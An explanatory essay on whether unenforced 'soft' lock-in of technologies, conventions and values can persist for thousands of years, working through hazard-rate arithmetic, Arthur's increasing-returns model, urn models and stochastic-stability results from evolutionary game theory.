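# Can soft lock-in last for thousands of years or longer?

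## What is soft lock-in, and what would it take for it to last?

Lock-in happens when some feature of society, such as a technology, an institution, a ruling group or a set of values, becomes so entrenched that it is unlikely to change. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to explain how an early choice, sometimes an accidental one, can keep shaping what people do long after the reasons for it have gone. Philosophers who study the far future have since used the term to ask whether some arrangement could last for thousands or even millions of years.

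Soft lock-in is entrenchment that nobody enforces. Suppose the parents of a school class organise everything through one messaging app. Several of them dislike it, and a better one is free. But the class keeps using the app because a parent who switches alone misses the messages, nobody wants to persuade thirty families to switch, and most parents never think about it.

Hard lock-in is entrenchment maintained by an actor or system that is able and willing to block the alternatives. For example, a phone operator may lock a phone before selling it so that it rejects a rival network's SIM card. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill gives the larger example of Elizabeth I's Act of Uniformity, which outlawed the Catholic Mass and penalised people who stayed away from Anglican services. Soft lock-in can turn into hard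 lock-in, which is called hardening. This would happen if the owner of the parents' app started to block messages from other apps.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), drawing on the political scientist Paul Pierson, attributes lock-in more often to coordination effects, sunk costs, organisational routines and sometimes small chance events than to technical superiority. These are all forms of path dependence, in which the outcome of a process depends on its history as well as on present conditions. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, treats lock-in as the stricter form of path dependence, in which a past choice makes the alternatives effectively unavailable. The parents fit that description slightly awkwardly, because each of them could install the better app in a minute, but they have no way to coordinate the switch.

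### Defining lock-in over very long periods

A civilisational timescale ranges from about a thousand years to a large fraction of civilisation's lifetime. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) defines the far future as starting a thousand years from now and conservatively estimates that civilisation could survive on Earth for about 500 million years.

Over such periods, "hard to change" is a poor definition of lock-in. The philosopher Toby Ord used a similar definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where lock-in means that key aspects of civilisation's future have become almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that this depends on who would make the change and what counts as an option for them. The definition is hardest to apply to agents designed to dislike the change. MacAskill has a similar worry about rulers who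 could change their society at any time but never will.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead define lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the long-term future locks in at a particular time if, before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how it will turn out, and afterwards there is significantly less, with far fewer outcomes having a non-trivial probability. These probabilities are the ones an extremely well-informed observer would assign, someone who had watched millions of similar civilisations run their course.

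The parents' app fits this definition well on a small scale. In the first week of term, the class might have ended up on any of three apps. Once twenty families have joined one of them, a good observer can predict which app the class will be using next summer. Uncertainty can fall without anyone enforcing anything, so the definition covers both soft and hard lock-in. Its authors concede that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision to fix today's best guess forever from a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind.

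MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", and sets three conditions for it. The effect must be path-dependent, meaning that it could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently. It must be extremely persistent, with an expected duration that is a meaningful fraction of civilisation's, assuming that civilisation lasts a long time. And it must predictably influence the expected value of the future. The last condition excludes trivial effects, such as Tarsney's example of burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, which anyone can do and which makes a difference that lasts a million years, but from which nothing important follows.

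The two definitions don't specify how much uncertainty is "notable", how large a reduction is "significant", or how large a fraction of civilisation's lifetime is "meaningful". Forethought's essay says explicitly that no bright line divides lock-in from other path dependence, because those words have no precise thresholds. On this view, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence, so an arrangement can be more or less entrenched, and for a longer or shorter time.

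### Holders, structures and contents

It also matters whether a *holder*, a *structure* or a *content* would have to last. A holder is a particular firm, ruler or party. A structure is a pattern of positions, such as a market in which a few suppliers serve many customers who depend on them. A content is a value, belief or rule.

Holders can change while the structure stays the same. If three new firms replace all three suppliers in a market, customers still have three suppliers to choose from. The content can also outlast a long series of holders. MacAskill gives the example of the United States, whose founders wrote liberal values into a constitution. Those values have persisted in modified but recognisable form for some 250 years, through every change of president. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any particular person or regime.

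The examples in *AGI and Lock-in* also divide into content and structure. Global value lock-in is an example of locked-in content, in which all powerful actors end up with values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. In another example, many independent groups send out waves of space colonists in different directions, after which global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. This structure would remain whoever led the colonies and whatever they believed.

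So structures and contents may last even when holders do not. If leading firms keep going bankrupt, for example, the market may stay just as concentrated. Whether something has lasted also depends on how specifically it is described. "Liberal values in recognisable form" have lasted since the American founding, but the exact text of the Constitution lasted only until the first amendments of 1791. Anyone who claims that something has or hasn't persisted needs to say how much it can change and still count as the same thing.

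### The arithmetic of lasting

The standard tool for analysing how long an arrangement will last is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it ends, given that it has lasted so far. Ord sets out the mathematics in *The Lindy Effect* (2023). If the hazard rate is a constant k, the chance of surviving beyond time t is S(t) = e^(−kt), and the chance of lasting any further period doesn't depend on age. For example, an institution with a constant hazard rate of 1% a year is as likely to survive another century when it is 500 years old as when it is one year old.

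The half-life, the time by which an arrangement has a 50% chance of having ended, is then 0.693 divided by k. A half-life of 100 years means a hazard of about 6.9 in 1,000 a year. A thousand years is ten half-lives, so the chance of lasting that long is one half to the tenth power, which is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%.

| Half-life | Hazard per year | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
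|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0069 | 0.1% | effectively zero |
| 1,000 years | 0.00069 | 50% | effectively zero |
| 10,000 years | 0.000069 | 93% | effectively zero |
| 100,000 years | 0.0000069 | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.00000069 | 99.9% | 50% |

Even odds of lasting a million years thus require a hazard of about 7 in 10 million a year, ten thousand times lower than that of something with a half-life of a century. An institution with a half-life of 10,000 years, which is longer than writing has existed, would still have less than a one in a billion billion billion chance of lasting a million years.

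All of this assumes a constant hazard, but the chance of lasting is much higher if the hazard falls with age. Ord works through a case in which the hazard at age t is 1/t, so that it is 1% a year at age 100 and 0.1% a year at age 1,000. Anything then has a one-in-two chance of doubling its present age, a one-in-three chance of tripling it, and so on. A century-old institution has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of lasting another thousand years, compared with 0.1% under the constant hazard. Its chance of lasting another million years is about 1 in 10,000, which is small but no longer negligible. If the hazard falls faster still, so that its sum over all future time is finite, the arrangement has a real chance of never ending.

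Older institutions often seem to have lower hazards. The Lindy effect in Ord's title is the statistical tendency for things with longer pasts, such as a book that has stayed in print for three hundred years, to have longer futures. But a falling hazard in a group does not mean that any member is getting stronger. In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) explain that as a group of people, animals or machines ages, the members at highest risk tend to leave first, so the pattern for the whole group can differ surprisingly from the pattern for any member.

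Suppose there are 1,000 institutions, of which 900 are fragile, with a half-life of 50 years, and 100 are sturdy, with a half-life of 1,000 years. Each institution's risk of failing stays constant over time. At the start, the average risk is about 1.25% a year. After 500 years, roughly one fragile institution and 71 sturdy ones remain, and the average risk is under 0.09% a year. The average falls because nearly all the fragile institutions have failed, but a historian who saw only these figures might conclude that institutions become more durable with age.

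Ord shows that the same thing happens with a single case whose hazard is constant but unknown. Each year it survives is evidence against the higher rates, so a reasonable forecast of its remaining life gets longer even though it is no more robust than before. This can happen even with things that are wearing out, provided their hazard does not grow too fast, so something that has lasted a long time may still be in slow decline. Exponential growth in the hazard, as in old people, is fast enough to prevent the effect.

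This winnowing has a limit. Ord notes that if every possible hazard lies above some minimum, survival eventually settles back into ordinary exponential decay and the Lindy effect fades. In the invented case, the sturdy institutions set that minimum, so the survivors' half-life never exceeds 1,000 years. For soft lock-in to have reasonable odds of lasting a million years, either some arrangements must start with a hazard near 7 in 10 million per year, or something must make arrangements sturdier as they age. Learning from past shocks could do that, and so could a growing body of users and habits. We cannot tell which is true from the survivors' age alone.

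### When outside events cancel an effect

Tarsney built a model around a related objection to longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future. The objection is that such effects may not last. Tarsney imagines an action that puts the world into a better state when it would otherwise have been in a worse one. The difference lasts only if both states are persistent. If the world would soon have moved from the worse state to the better one anyway, the action made only a short-lived difference.

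An event can thus cancel an action's effect if it ends the state the action produced or would have produced that state anyway. Suppose reformers get a country to adopt a bill of rights. Their effect ends if a coup abolishes it two centuries later. It also ends once a later movement would have brought in the same rights without them, even if the rights themselves last for ten thousand years. Tarsney calls both kinds "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes they arrive at a constant rate r. The chance that the action still matters after time t is then e^(−rt), the same curve as before. If the state is worth a fixed amount v per year, and the action raises the chance of starting out in it by p, the action's expected value is the sum of p × v × e^(−rt) over all the years until the planet becomes uninhabitable.

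As an example, Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on public health in poor countries with spending it on preventing pandemics that could end civilisation. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and with humanity confined to Earth, preventing pandemics has the higher expected value only if r is below about 12 in a billion a year, which is a half-life of nearly 60 million years. If humanity spreads to other stars, a half-life of roughly 5,000 years is enough. Tarsney does not settle on a value for r, but he thinks it is below one in a hundred a year and sees no clear reason to exclude values so small that they would not matter over 100 trillion years.

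Those figures concern extinction, which is very hard to reverse. Tarsney remarks that the effects of institutional reforms and changes in social values are "relatively easy to undo, or to achieve at some later date", and that r may therefore be significantly higher for them. He offers this as an intuition, without data. He also allows that some features of institutions or values might have several stable states and rarely leave the one they are in, and that long-lived religions suggest the right mix of ideas, traditions and institutions can make values last.

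### Decay or compounding

On one view, soft lock-in decays. Somebody invents a better alternative, a competitor finds a way around the cost of switching, or a generation grows up without the habit. Each of these can act as a nullifying event, and if such events keep occurring at a roughly steady rate, the chance that the lock-in survives falls exponentially over time. Tarsney's 2019 draft calls this hypothesis "Weak Attractors", on which people may be able to shift the world's state a century from now, but their influence "fades out" well before a million years. MacAskill, who argues against the view, grants that civilisation has so far been in constant flux.

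The rival answer is that entrenchment compounds. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in the end. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will probably end up in one given enough time. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability of having entered one is about 63% after a thousand years and above 99.99% after ten thousand. The stability does not have to be complete at the start, because a few secure decades can be used to prepare for a few secure centuries, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a form of entrenchment that needs no ruler, in which a feedback loop between institutions, users and AI systems produces a "compounding deceleration" of change.

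Both answers are consistent with the arithmetic. A society could go through hundreds of arrangements, each with a half-life of a century, and then enter one that it never leaves. But the compounding answer requires such a state to exist, and for soft lock-in the state must last without anyone enforcing it. Some of the cases in *AGI and Lock-in* have an enforcer, such as an institution with the military power to defend itself, while others, like the scattered space colonies, have none. The two answers differ on whether costs, habits and coordination failures can, without an enforcer, reduce the yearly chance of leaving a state from 7 in 1,000 to 7 in 10 million and keep it there.

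## When does an early lead become irreversible?

Economists have a standard model of entrenchment without an enforcer. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) modeled two new technologies competing to replace an old one, each becoming more attractive as more people adopt it. In this model, one of them eventually wins every new adopter, and chance decides which.

### Arthur's model of two technologies

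Technologies A and B are both better than the machine everybody uses now. People keep the old machine until it breaks, then must immediately choose A or B and keep it for good. Half of them, the R type, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S type, prefer B. But everyone also benefits from earlier adoptions of the technology they choose, because use brings experience and improvements. The payoff therefore has a fixed part and a part that grows with n_A or n_B, the number of people who have already chosen that technology.

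| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S adopter | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

In a numerical example of the model by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, each type's favourite technology starts at 10 points and the other at 8, and every ten earlier adoptions add one point, so r and s are both 0.1.

An S adopter, who naturally prefers B, chooses A when a_S + s × n_A is greater than b_S + s × n_B, which means that A's lead, n_A − n_B, is greater than (b_S − a_S)/s. In Puffert's example that is (10 − 8)/0.1, or 20. Likewise, R adopters, who naturally prefer A, choose B when B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r, which is also 20. So if 80 people have chosen A and fewer than 60 have chosen B, even the people who naturally prefer B do better with A. Each of them who chooses A adds to its lead, which gives the next one a stronger reason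 to do the same.

Whether A or B reaches its threshold first depends on the order in which the old machines break. To an observer who doesn't know that order, the sequence of adopters looks like a series of coin tosses. Each R adopter raises A's lead by one and each S adopter lowers it by one, so the lead follows a random walk until it hits one of the thresholds.

Lock-in takes D² adoptions on average, where D is the lead, in either direction, at which the walk stops. If the lead is d, its square after the next adoption is either (d + 1)² or (d − 1)², which average d² + 1. The square of the lead therefore grows by one per adoption on average, and it is D² when the walk stops. If adopters who are exactly indifferent follow the majority, D is 20 here and the market locks in after 400 adoptions on average. If earlier adoptions mattered only a tenth as much, D would be 200 and the average would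 be 40,000. How long that is in years depends on how fast people adopt.

Early adopters have a lot of influence. If A leads by x, its chance of winning is (x + D)/2D, where D is the lead that locks in the market. This is a standard result about gamblers who bet until one of them is ruined. In Puffert's example, a lead of 10 gives A a 75% chance of taking the market. The first adopter changes A's chance by 2.5 percentage points, and anyone who adopts after lock-in doesn't change it.

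### Reflecting and absorbing barriers

Some technologies become less attractive as more people use them. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the suitable dam sites run out. The model represents this with negative values of r and s. Once A is 20 ahead, it has become so unattractive that R adopters switch to B, and everyone chooses whichever technology is behind. The lead then shrinks, so mathematicians call the threshold a reflecting barrier. After a million adoptions, each technology has half the market, give or take about ten adopters, whatever happened early on.

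If earlier adoptions make no difference, there are no barriers and the lead wanders freely, but it grows only with the square root of the number of adoptions. After a million adoptions, the lead is typically around 1,000, so each share is within about 0.05 percentage points of 50%.

With increasing returns, the thresholds become absorbing barriers, so once a walk reaches one, every later adopter chooses the same technology. This lock-in becomes harder to reverse with time. When A leads by 1,000, an S adopter gains 98 points by choosing A over B, so a government that wanted to revive B would have to offer a subsidy of more than 98 points on a product first worth 10. Arthur points out that a smaller subsidy has no effect, while a larger one could swing the whole market to B and drive A out.

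### Urn models

Arthur's adopters respond to the lead. In a related family of models, they respond to market shares, and an early lead can then be permanent without becoming a monopoly. One example is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one black ball. Each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987) explain in *Non-Linear Urn Processes* that the share of red balls always settles down, but is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

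An urn that is 70% red has a 70% chance of gaining another red ball, so the share of red balls has no tendency to rise or fall. Each new ball also matters less than the last. The tenth can shift the share by several percentage points, and the ten-thousandth by at most a hundredth of a point. The share therefore settles, and the first few draws largely decide whether red ends up with 12% or 83%.

More general urns let the chance of adding a red ball be any function of red's current share. Red's share tends to rise if that chance is higher than the share and fall if it is lower. Franchini and Balzan (2022), in *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns*, describe a case in which each new customer asks an odd number of earlier customers what they bought and copies the majority. Suppose each asks three people and product A has 60% of the market. The chance that at least two of the three bought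 A is 64.8%, so A's share tends to rise, and the higher it gets, the more likely the next customer is to buy A. One product almost surely ends up with the whole market.

Even a little independence among customers prevents one product from taking the whole market. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) analyzes a version of the model in which each customer follows the majority in their sample with probability p and otherwise buys the other product. If p is below 5/6, the products end up with equal shares. If p is 0.9, one settles at about 85% and the other keeps about 15% indefinitely.

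*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) gives the exact condition for one option to take every adoption after some point. Here F(k) is the attractiveness of an option that already has k adopters. This monopoly is certain if the infinite sum 1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + … is finite for at least one option, and impossible otherwise. The reason can be seen in an equivalent model where each option gains adopters independently and waits an average of 1/F(k) for its next one. If an option's average waits add up to a finite time, it gains infinitely many adopters in a finite time, and the first option to do so leaves its rivals stuck at whatever number they had reached.

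If attractiveness is proportional to k raised to some power, the sum is finite only when the power is above 1, so an option with twice as many adopters must be more than twice as attractive. When the power is exactly 1, the process is the Pólya urn again, and when it is below 1, the final shares don't depend on early history. So knowing that success breeds success isn't enough to tell whether an early lead will last.

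The result also depends on how different the adopters are and how closely their markets are connected. In *Competing Technologies, International Diffusion and the Rate of Convergence*, Bassanini and Dosi (1998) use a counterexample to the common reading of Arthur to show that returns that rise without limit are neither necessary nor sufficient for monopoly. Elsewhere they explain that the outcome depends on how strong the returns are relative to how much adopters' preferences vary. In Puffert's example, if the types differed by 200 points instead of 2, lock-in would require a lead of 2,000 and take four million adoptions on average.

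Separate markets can also keep different winners, as France and the English-speaking countries did with typewriter keyboards. *The phase transition for domination in two interacting urns with power reinforcement* (2026) analyses two urns that each draw from their combined contents with probability p and otherwise from their own. A proof on which the paper builds shows that, under strong reinforcement, one colour is guaranteed to take over both urns only if p, the strength of the link between them, exceeds some minimum. Mathematicians had conjectured that any link, however weak, would be enough.

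### What the permanence depends on

These theorems describe what happens after infinitely many adoptions under fixed rules. Bassanini and Dosi conclude that markets usually approach stable sharing so slowly that the environment changes first. Monopoly arrives faster, but its permanence depends on the rules staying the same. Arthur's rules also exclude most of the ways a lock-in might end. His adopters never choose again, no third technology arrives, nobody acts strategically, and returns rise forever.

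Arthur presents these as simplifications, and relaxing them doesn't always weaken lock-in. For example, Arthur (1989) notes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that if people try to predict what others will choose, their expectations can make lock-in worse. But lock-in lasts only if the increasing returns continue. In *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008) simulated a version of the model with a bell curve of preferences instead of two types, and switched the increasing returns off at various points, including after lock-in. They concluded that "there is no lock-in without further stabilizing returns". In Puffert's example, without the bonus for earlier adoptions, S adopters go back to choosing B and the shares drift towards 50%. If existing users can also reconsider, a different model is needed to estimate how often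 enough of them will deviate at the same time to end the lock-in.

Urn models usually leave out invention too. Marengo and Zeppini's *The arrival of the new* calls them "closed world" models, and starts from an urn that Fred Hoppe devised to let in new options. It contains one black ball, and whoever draws it adds a ball of a new colour. New colours never stop appearing, but after 1,000 draws the chance of one is only about 1 in 1,000 per draw, and it keeps falling. Each newcomer also starts with a single ball among more than a thousand, so its chance of ever reaching half the urn is at most about 1 in 500. Over all later draws, the chance that any newcomer ever reaches half the urn is therefore at most about 0.2%. An incumbent can be nearly safe forever even if new options keep appearing, provided that they are no better than what people already have.

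Marengo and Zeppini then add another black ball whenever a new colour is fitter than the average of the existing ones, so each such success makes further innovation more likely. In their simulations, established colours hold their position for a while and then lose it to newer ones.

Suppose an incumbent with n adopters has a bonus of g(n) on top of its basic quality, and a newcomer with no adopters has no bonus. The next person chooses the newcomer if its basic quality exceeds the incumbent's by more than g(n). The newcomer's bonus then starts to grow and the gap between the two bonuses shrinks, so later adopters with the same tastes also choose the newcomer. The table shows how much better the newcomer must be for three invented versions of g(n).

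| Incumbent's adopters | Bonus rises by 0.1 per adopter | Bonus rises by 2 for each tenfold increase | Bonus levels off at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 9.9 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 12 | just under 10 |
| 1 billion | 100 million | 18 | just under 10 |

If the returns to adoption level off, a newcomer that is 10 points better can win no matter how old or popular the incumbent is. If returns keep rising, each adoption raises the improvement a newcomer needs, so the incumbent becomes harder to displace as it ages.

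Lock-in can last much longer if the improvement needed to displace the incumbent grows faster than the quality of the alternatives. Suppose that one challenger appears each year, and the chance that it is more than x points better than the incumbent is e^(−x/2). If a challenger needs to be 10 points better to displace the incumbent, the chance of displacement is about 0.67% a year, which gives the incumbent a half-life of about a century. Now suppose that the required improvement starts at 10 points but rises by 0.1 every year. The yearly chances then add up to only about 0.14 over all future time, and the incumbent has roughly a seven in eight chance of never being displaced. But if the challengers also improve by 0.1 points every year, the yearly chance stays at 0.67% and the half-life is again about a century.

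Many benefits of popularity have a ceiling. A messaging app can't gain more users once everybody has it, and Arthur allows that the gains from experience may run out, in which case two technologies can share a market. Benefits that accumulate over time, such as a legal system's stock of precedents, are more likely to keep growing without an obvious limit. Even when the benefits have a ceiling, an early lead may be irreversible if no sufficiently superior alternative is possible. Driving on the left is about as good as driving on the right, so switching sides would never benefit the first driver enough to justify the risk of a head-on collision.

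### Wouldn't somebody profit from fixing it?

Arthur assumed that nobody owns or promotes either technology. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that this assumption leaves out the people with the most to gain from preventing a bad lock-in. They use another of Arthur's examples, in which everyone has the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 points plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, while B is worth 4 plus 0.3. The first person chooses A and so does everyone else, although B would have been worth more than A with the same large number of users.

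But suppose a firm owns B and knows these payoffs. It could pay the first adopter slightly over 6 points to choose B, the second slightly over 5.7, and so on until the twenty-first needs almost no payment, for a total of about 63 points. The next 80 adopters would then be better off with B by a total of 948 points, and the firm could charge them for some of that gain. Liebowitz and Margolis make the same argument about landowners who subsidise the first businesses to settle in a new location and recover the money from later rents.

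Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, history matters but does no harm. In the second, people regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third, a better arrangement is feasible and somebody knows it, or could find out, yet people still don't adopt it. They think only the third would be a market failure, and that it should be rare because it leaves profits unclaimed.

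One reply is that people seldom know the payoffs in advance. Puffert argues that the cases in this literature typically involve imperfect foresight, so a market may lock in before anyone knows which technology would have been better. *A behavioral model of path dependency* describes inefficient outcomes that nobody could profit from correcting. The economic historian Paul David rejects the framing in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, arguing that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure.

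The QWERTY keyboard became the test case. David claimed that typists were stuck with it even though the Dvorak layout was better. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the evidence for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most, too little to justify retraining. That is a good argument that QWERTY is not a costly mistake, but QWERTY is still entrenched, because people will keep using a layout that isn't worth replacing.

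The correction also gets more expensive with delay. If 1,000 people have already chosen A in Arthur's second example, B's owner must spend about 18,800 points to get B started, which is 300 times the original cost, and then wait for enough new adopters to repay the investment. Many of the things that might last for thousands of years have no owner to make such an investment. Someone who designed a better language could pay the first few thousand people to learn it, but couldn't charge the millions who spoke it afterwards.

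## If people sometimes break a convention, how long until it falls?

In Arthur's model, adopters never reconsider, so a technology that wins keeps its users for good. But people can abandon a convention, such as a unit of measurement or a form of greeting, whenever they like, and a few usually do. Game theorists have worked out how long a convention lasts if everyone has a small chance of breaking it.

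### The tipping share

Suppose the traders in a town meet in pairs and quote weights in either pounds or kilos. They make a deal only if both use the same unit, and the deal is worth more to them if they use kilos because the arithmetic is easier.

| | The other trader uses pounds | The other trader uses kilos |
|---|---|---|
| You use pounds | 2 points | 0 |
| You use kilos | 0 | 3 points |

If a share x of the traders uses kilos, a trader who meets the others at random expects 3x points from using kilos and 2(1 − x) from using pounds. Kilos are at least as good as pounds once x reaches 40%, which is the tipping share for leaving pounds. In any game like this, the tipping share is the loss from breaking the old convention alone, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from breaking the new one alone. Here that is 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. To go back from kilos to pounds, 60% of the traders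 would have to switch.

If nobody ever deviated, a town that started with pounds would use them forever, even though kilos are better for everyone. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) allows people to deviate at random in every period, so the town can't get stuck with pounds forever.

In a simplified version of their model, each trader first has a 10% chance of deviating, which means switching units at random. Everyone then looks at the new shares and adopts the unit that pays better, or kilos if there is a tie. In a town of ten traders, pounds fall when four or more traders deviate in the same period, which has a chance of about 1 in 78. Kilos fall only when seven or more deviate, a chance of about 1 in 110,000. So the town switches back and forth forever but spends 99.9% of its time using kilos. If the deviation rate is 1% instead of 10%,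 the share of time using kilos rises to more than 99.9999%.

Mailath and colleagues proved that, as deviations become rarer, a large population spends almost all its time at the less risky convention, the one you would choose if you thought the other person was equally likely to follow either. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) found a similar result for people who respond to incomplete information about what others did in the past and occasionally make mistakes. Young calls the convention that prevails as mistakes become rarer "stochastically stable".

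The less risky convention can be the worse one. Suppose a pounds user gets 4 points from trading with another pounds user and 3 from trading with a kilos user, while a kilos user gets 5 from trading with another kilos user and nothing from trading with a pounds user. Everyone would be better off if the whole town used kilos, but the tipping share for leaving pounds is now 67%, and in the long run the town nearly always uses pounds.

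### From escapable to permanent in practice

These results describe what happens over infinite time, and the wait for a convention to fall can be extremely long. In the original game, with a 10% deviation rate, the wait depends on the size of the town.

| Traders | Deviations needed to leave pounds | Chance per period | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 in 78 | 78 periods |
| 20 | 8 | 1 in 2,400 | 2,400 periods |
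| 40 | 16 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1.7 million periods |
| 100 | 40 | 3 in 10^15 | 340 trillion periods |

*Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016) explains that the expected wait for a convention to fall grows exponentially with the population if people deviate at a constant rate. If traders reconsider once a year, a town of 40 would more likely than not still be using pounds after a million years. With 100 traders, the average wait would be about 11 million years even if they reconsidered every second. The town is certain to abandon pounds eventually, but in practice the convention is permanent, even though nobody enforces it.

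Making deviations rarer also lengthens the wait. With ten traders and a 1% deviation rate, the wait is about 500,000 periods instead of 78. So the conditions that make the long-run prediction most precise also make the long run take longest to arrive.

### What shortens the wait

The wait is much shorter if people respond only to their neighbours, as Ellison showed in 1993 with a model of people arranged in a ring. Suppose 100 traders have stalls around a circular market and deal only with the trader on either side. A trader with one neighbour using kilos and one using the old unit prefers kilos, because half is more than the 40% tipping share. If two adjacent traders switch to kilos at the same time, each gives the other a reason to continue, and the traders on either side of them switch too. If nobody else deviates, kilos take over the ring in about 50 periods. The chance that some adjacent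 pair deviates in a given period is about 60%. When everyone deals with everyone, the chance that enough traders deviate at once to reach the tipping share is 3 in 10^15.

Long-distance connections can undo this advantage. *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) describes work by Montanari and Saberi on networks of mostly local links, in which a better convention spreads more slowly as the proportion of distant links rises. Diseases, by contrast, spread fastest in well-connected networks. One infected contact can be enough to make you ill, but you have no reason to change units until a large enough share of your contacts have changed.

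Change is also faster when it can happen in small steps, as Ellison showed in *Basins of Attraction* (2000). Suppose the 100 traders could pass through a halfway convention, and each of the two steps needed only 20% of them to deviate. Each step would have about a 1 in 500 chance of happening per period, so the whole change would take about 1,000 periods instead of 340 trillion. A spelling reform that changes one rule at a time might work like this.

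How long a convention lasts also depends on whether people break it more often when they lose less by doing so. Kreindler and Young assume that they do, and that everyone can see what the whole population is doing. In their formula for the kilos game, a trader chooses kilos with probability e^(1.5βx) / (e^(1.5βx) + e^(β(1 − x))), where x is the share already using kilos and a lower β means more errors.

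If 10% of traders choose kilos when nobody else uses them, the formula implies that 16% will choose them when 10% of the town already uses them, and 25% when 20% does. The share choosing kilos stays higher than the share already using them until well over half the town has switched. Pounds are therefore no longer a stable convention, and even in a very large town, a majority will be using kilos after each trader has reconsidered about seven times.

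But if only 5% choose kilos at the start, the share using them stalls at around 10%, and the wait again grows exponentially with the population. The critical starting rate is about 6% in this game, and about 12% for an alternative only slightly better than the existing convention.

Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, extend this to people who see only their own contacts. If the initial error rate is at least 5% and the innovation is at least 2.5 times as good as the old convention, it reaches half the population in fewer than 80 revisions per person on average, whatever the shape of the network. In their example, a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider weekly and initially make the wrong choice one time in ten, most adopt it within seven months.

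A convention is unlikely to last for thousands of years if a much better alternative exists and people experiment fairly often. The conventions that take a long time to fall are those whose alternatives are only slightly better, or which people rarely question.

### Growing populations

In a town of fixed size, the convention of using pounds is certain to fall eventually. Sandholm and Pauzner (1997), in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, proved that its fall is not certain if the population grows, even extremely slowly.

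The proof starts from how quickly the chance of tipping falls as the population grows. If the deviation rate is ε and the tipping share is a, each additional person multiplies that chance by roughly (ε/a)^a × ((1 − ε)/(1 − a))^(1 − a). With a 10% deviation rate, this factor is 0.73 for leaving pounds and 0.47 for leaving kilos.

If the population after t periods is k × ln t, where ln is the natural logarithm, the chance of leaving pounds in period t is roughly 0.73^(k ln t), which equals 1/t^(0.31k). When k is above 3.21, the exponent is greater than 1 and the chances for all future periods add up to a finite number. A standard theorem in probability implies that the town can then leave pounds only a finite number of times. For kilos, k only has to exceed 1.33. There are therefore three possible outcomes.

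| Population after t periods | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Grows steadily and without limit, but more slowly than 1.33 × ln t | The town switches back and forth forever, but the chance of finding it on kilos approaches 100% |
| Grows at between 1.33 and 3.21 × ln t | The town settles on kilos for good |
| Grows faster than 3.21 × ln t | The town settles for good, and either unit may win |

Logarithmic growth is very slow. A town growing as 3.21 × ln t has 22 traders after a thousand periods, 44 after a million and 67 after a billion. Almost any population that keeps growing will exceed these numbers.

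The main theorem is that if the population grows at least logarithmically, the chance that it never leaves its first convention approaches 100% as the deviation rate approaches zero. For example, if a town of 100 traders grows by 1% per period and the deviation rate is 10%, the chance that it ever abandons pounds is less than 1 in 100 trillion. Sandholm and Pauzner write that in a growing population "only initial conditions matter", whereas the starting point makes no difference in the long run in the fixed population of Mailath and colleagues.

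The result still holds if people reconsider only occasionally, provided that growth is somewhat faster. In the simplest version, it also holds if people die, as long as the total population keeps growing quickly enough. A town of constant size can also settle permanently if deviations become rarer over time. With ten traders, the deviation rate has to fall faster than one over the fourth root of time, because four people must deviate at once to move the town away from pounds. Deviations could become rarer if, for example, AI assistants pull users towards their own past views.

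If the theorem applied to a civilisation that expanded for thousands of years, its founders would choose conventions for everyone who came later. A slightly worse convention could last forever because it came first, without anyone having to defend it.

But the theorem applies only if everyone interacts with everyone else. Sandholm and Pauzner expect the less risky convention to keep winning if people interact only with a fixed number of neighbours, because the number of deviators needed to start a change stays constant as the population grows. Growth can even speed up the change by creating more places for it to start. In a circular market of 1,000 traders, two neighbours will almost certainly switch to kilos together in any given period. An expanding civilisation might therefore keep changing its local customs while a standard that has to work everywhere becomes permanent.

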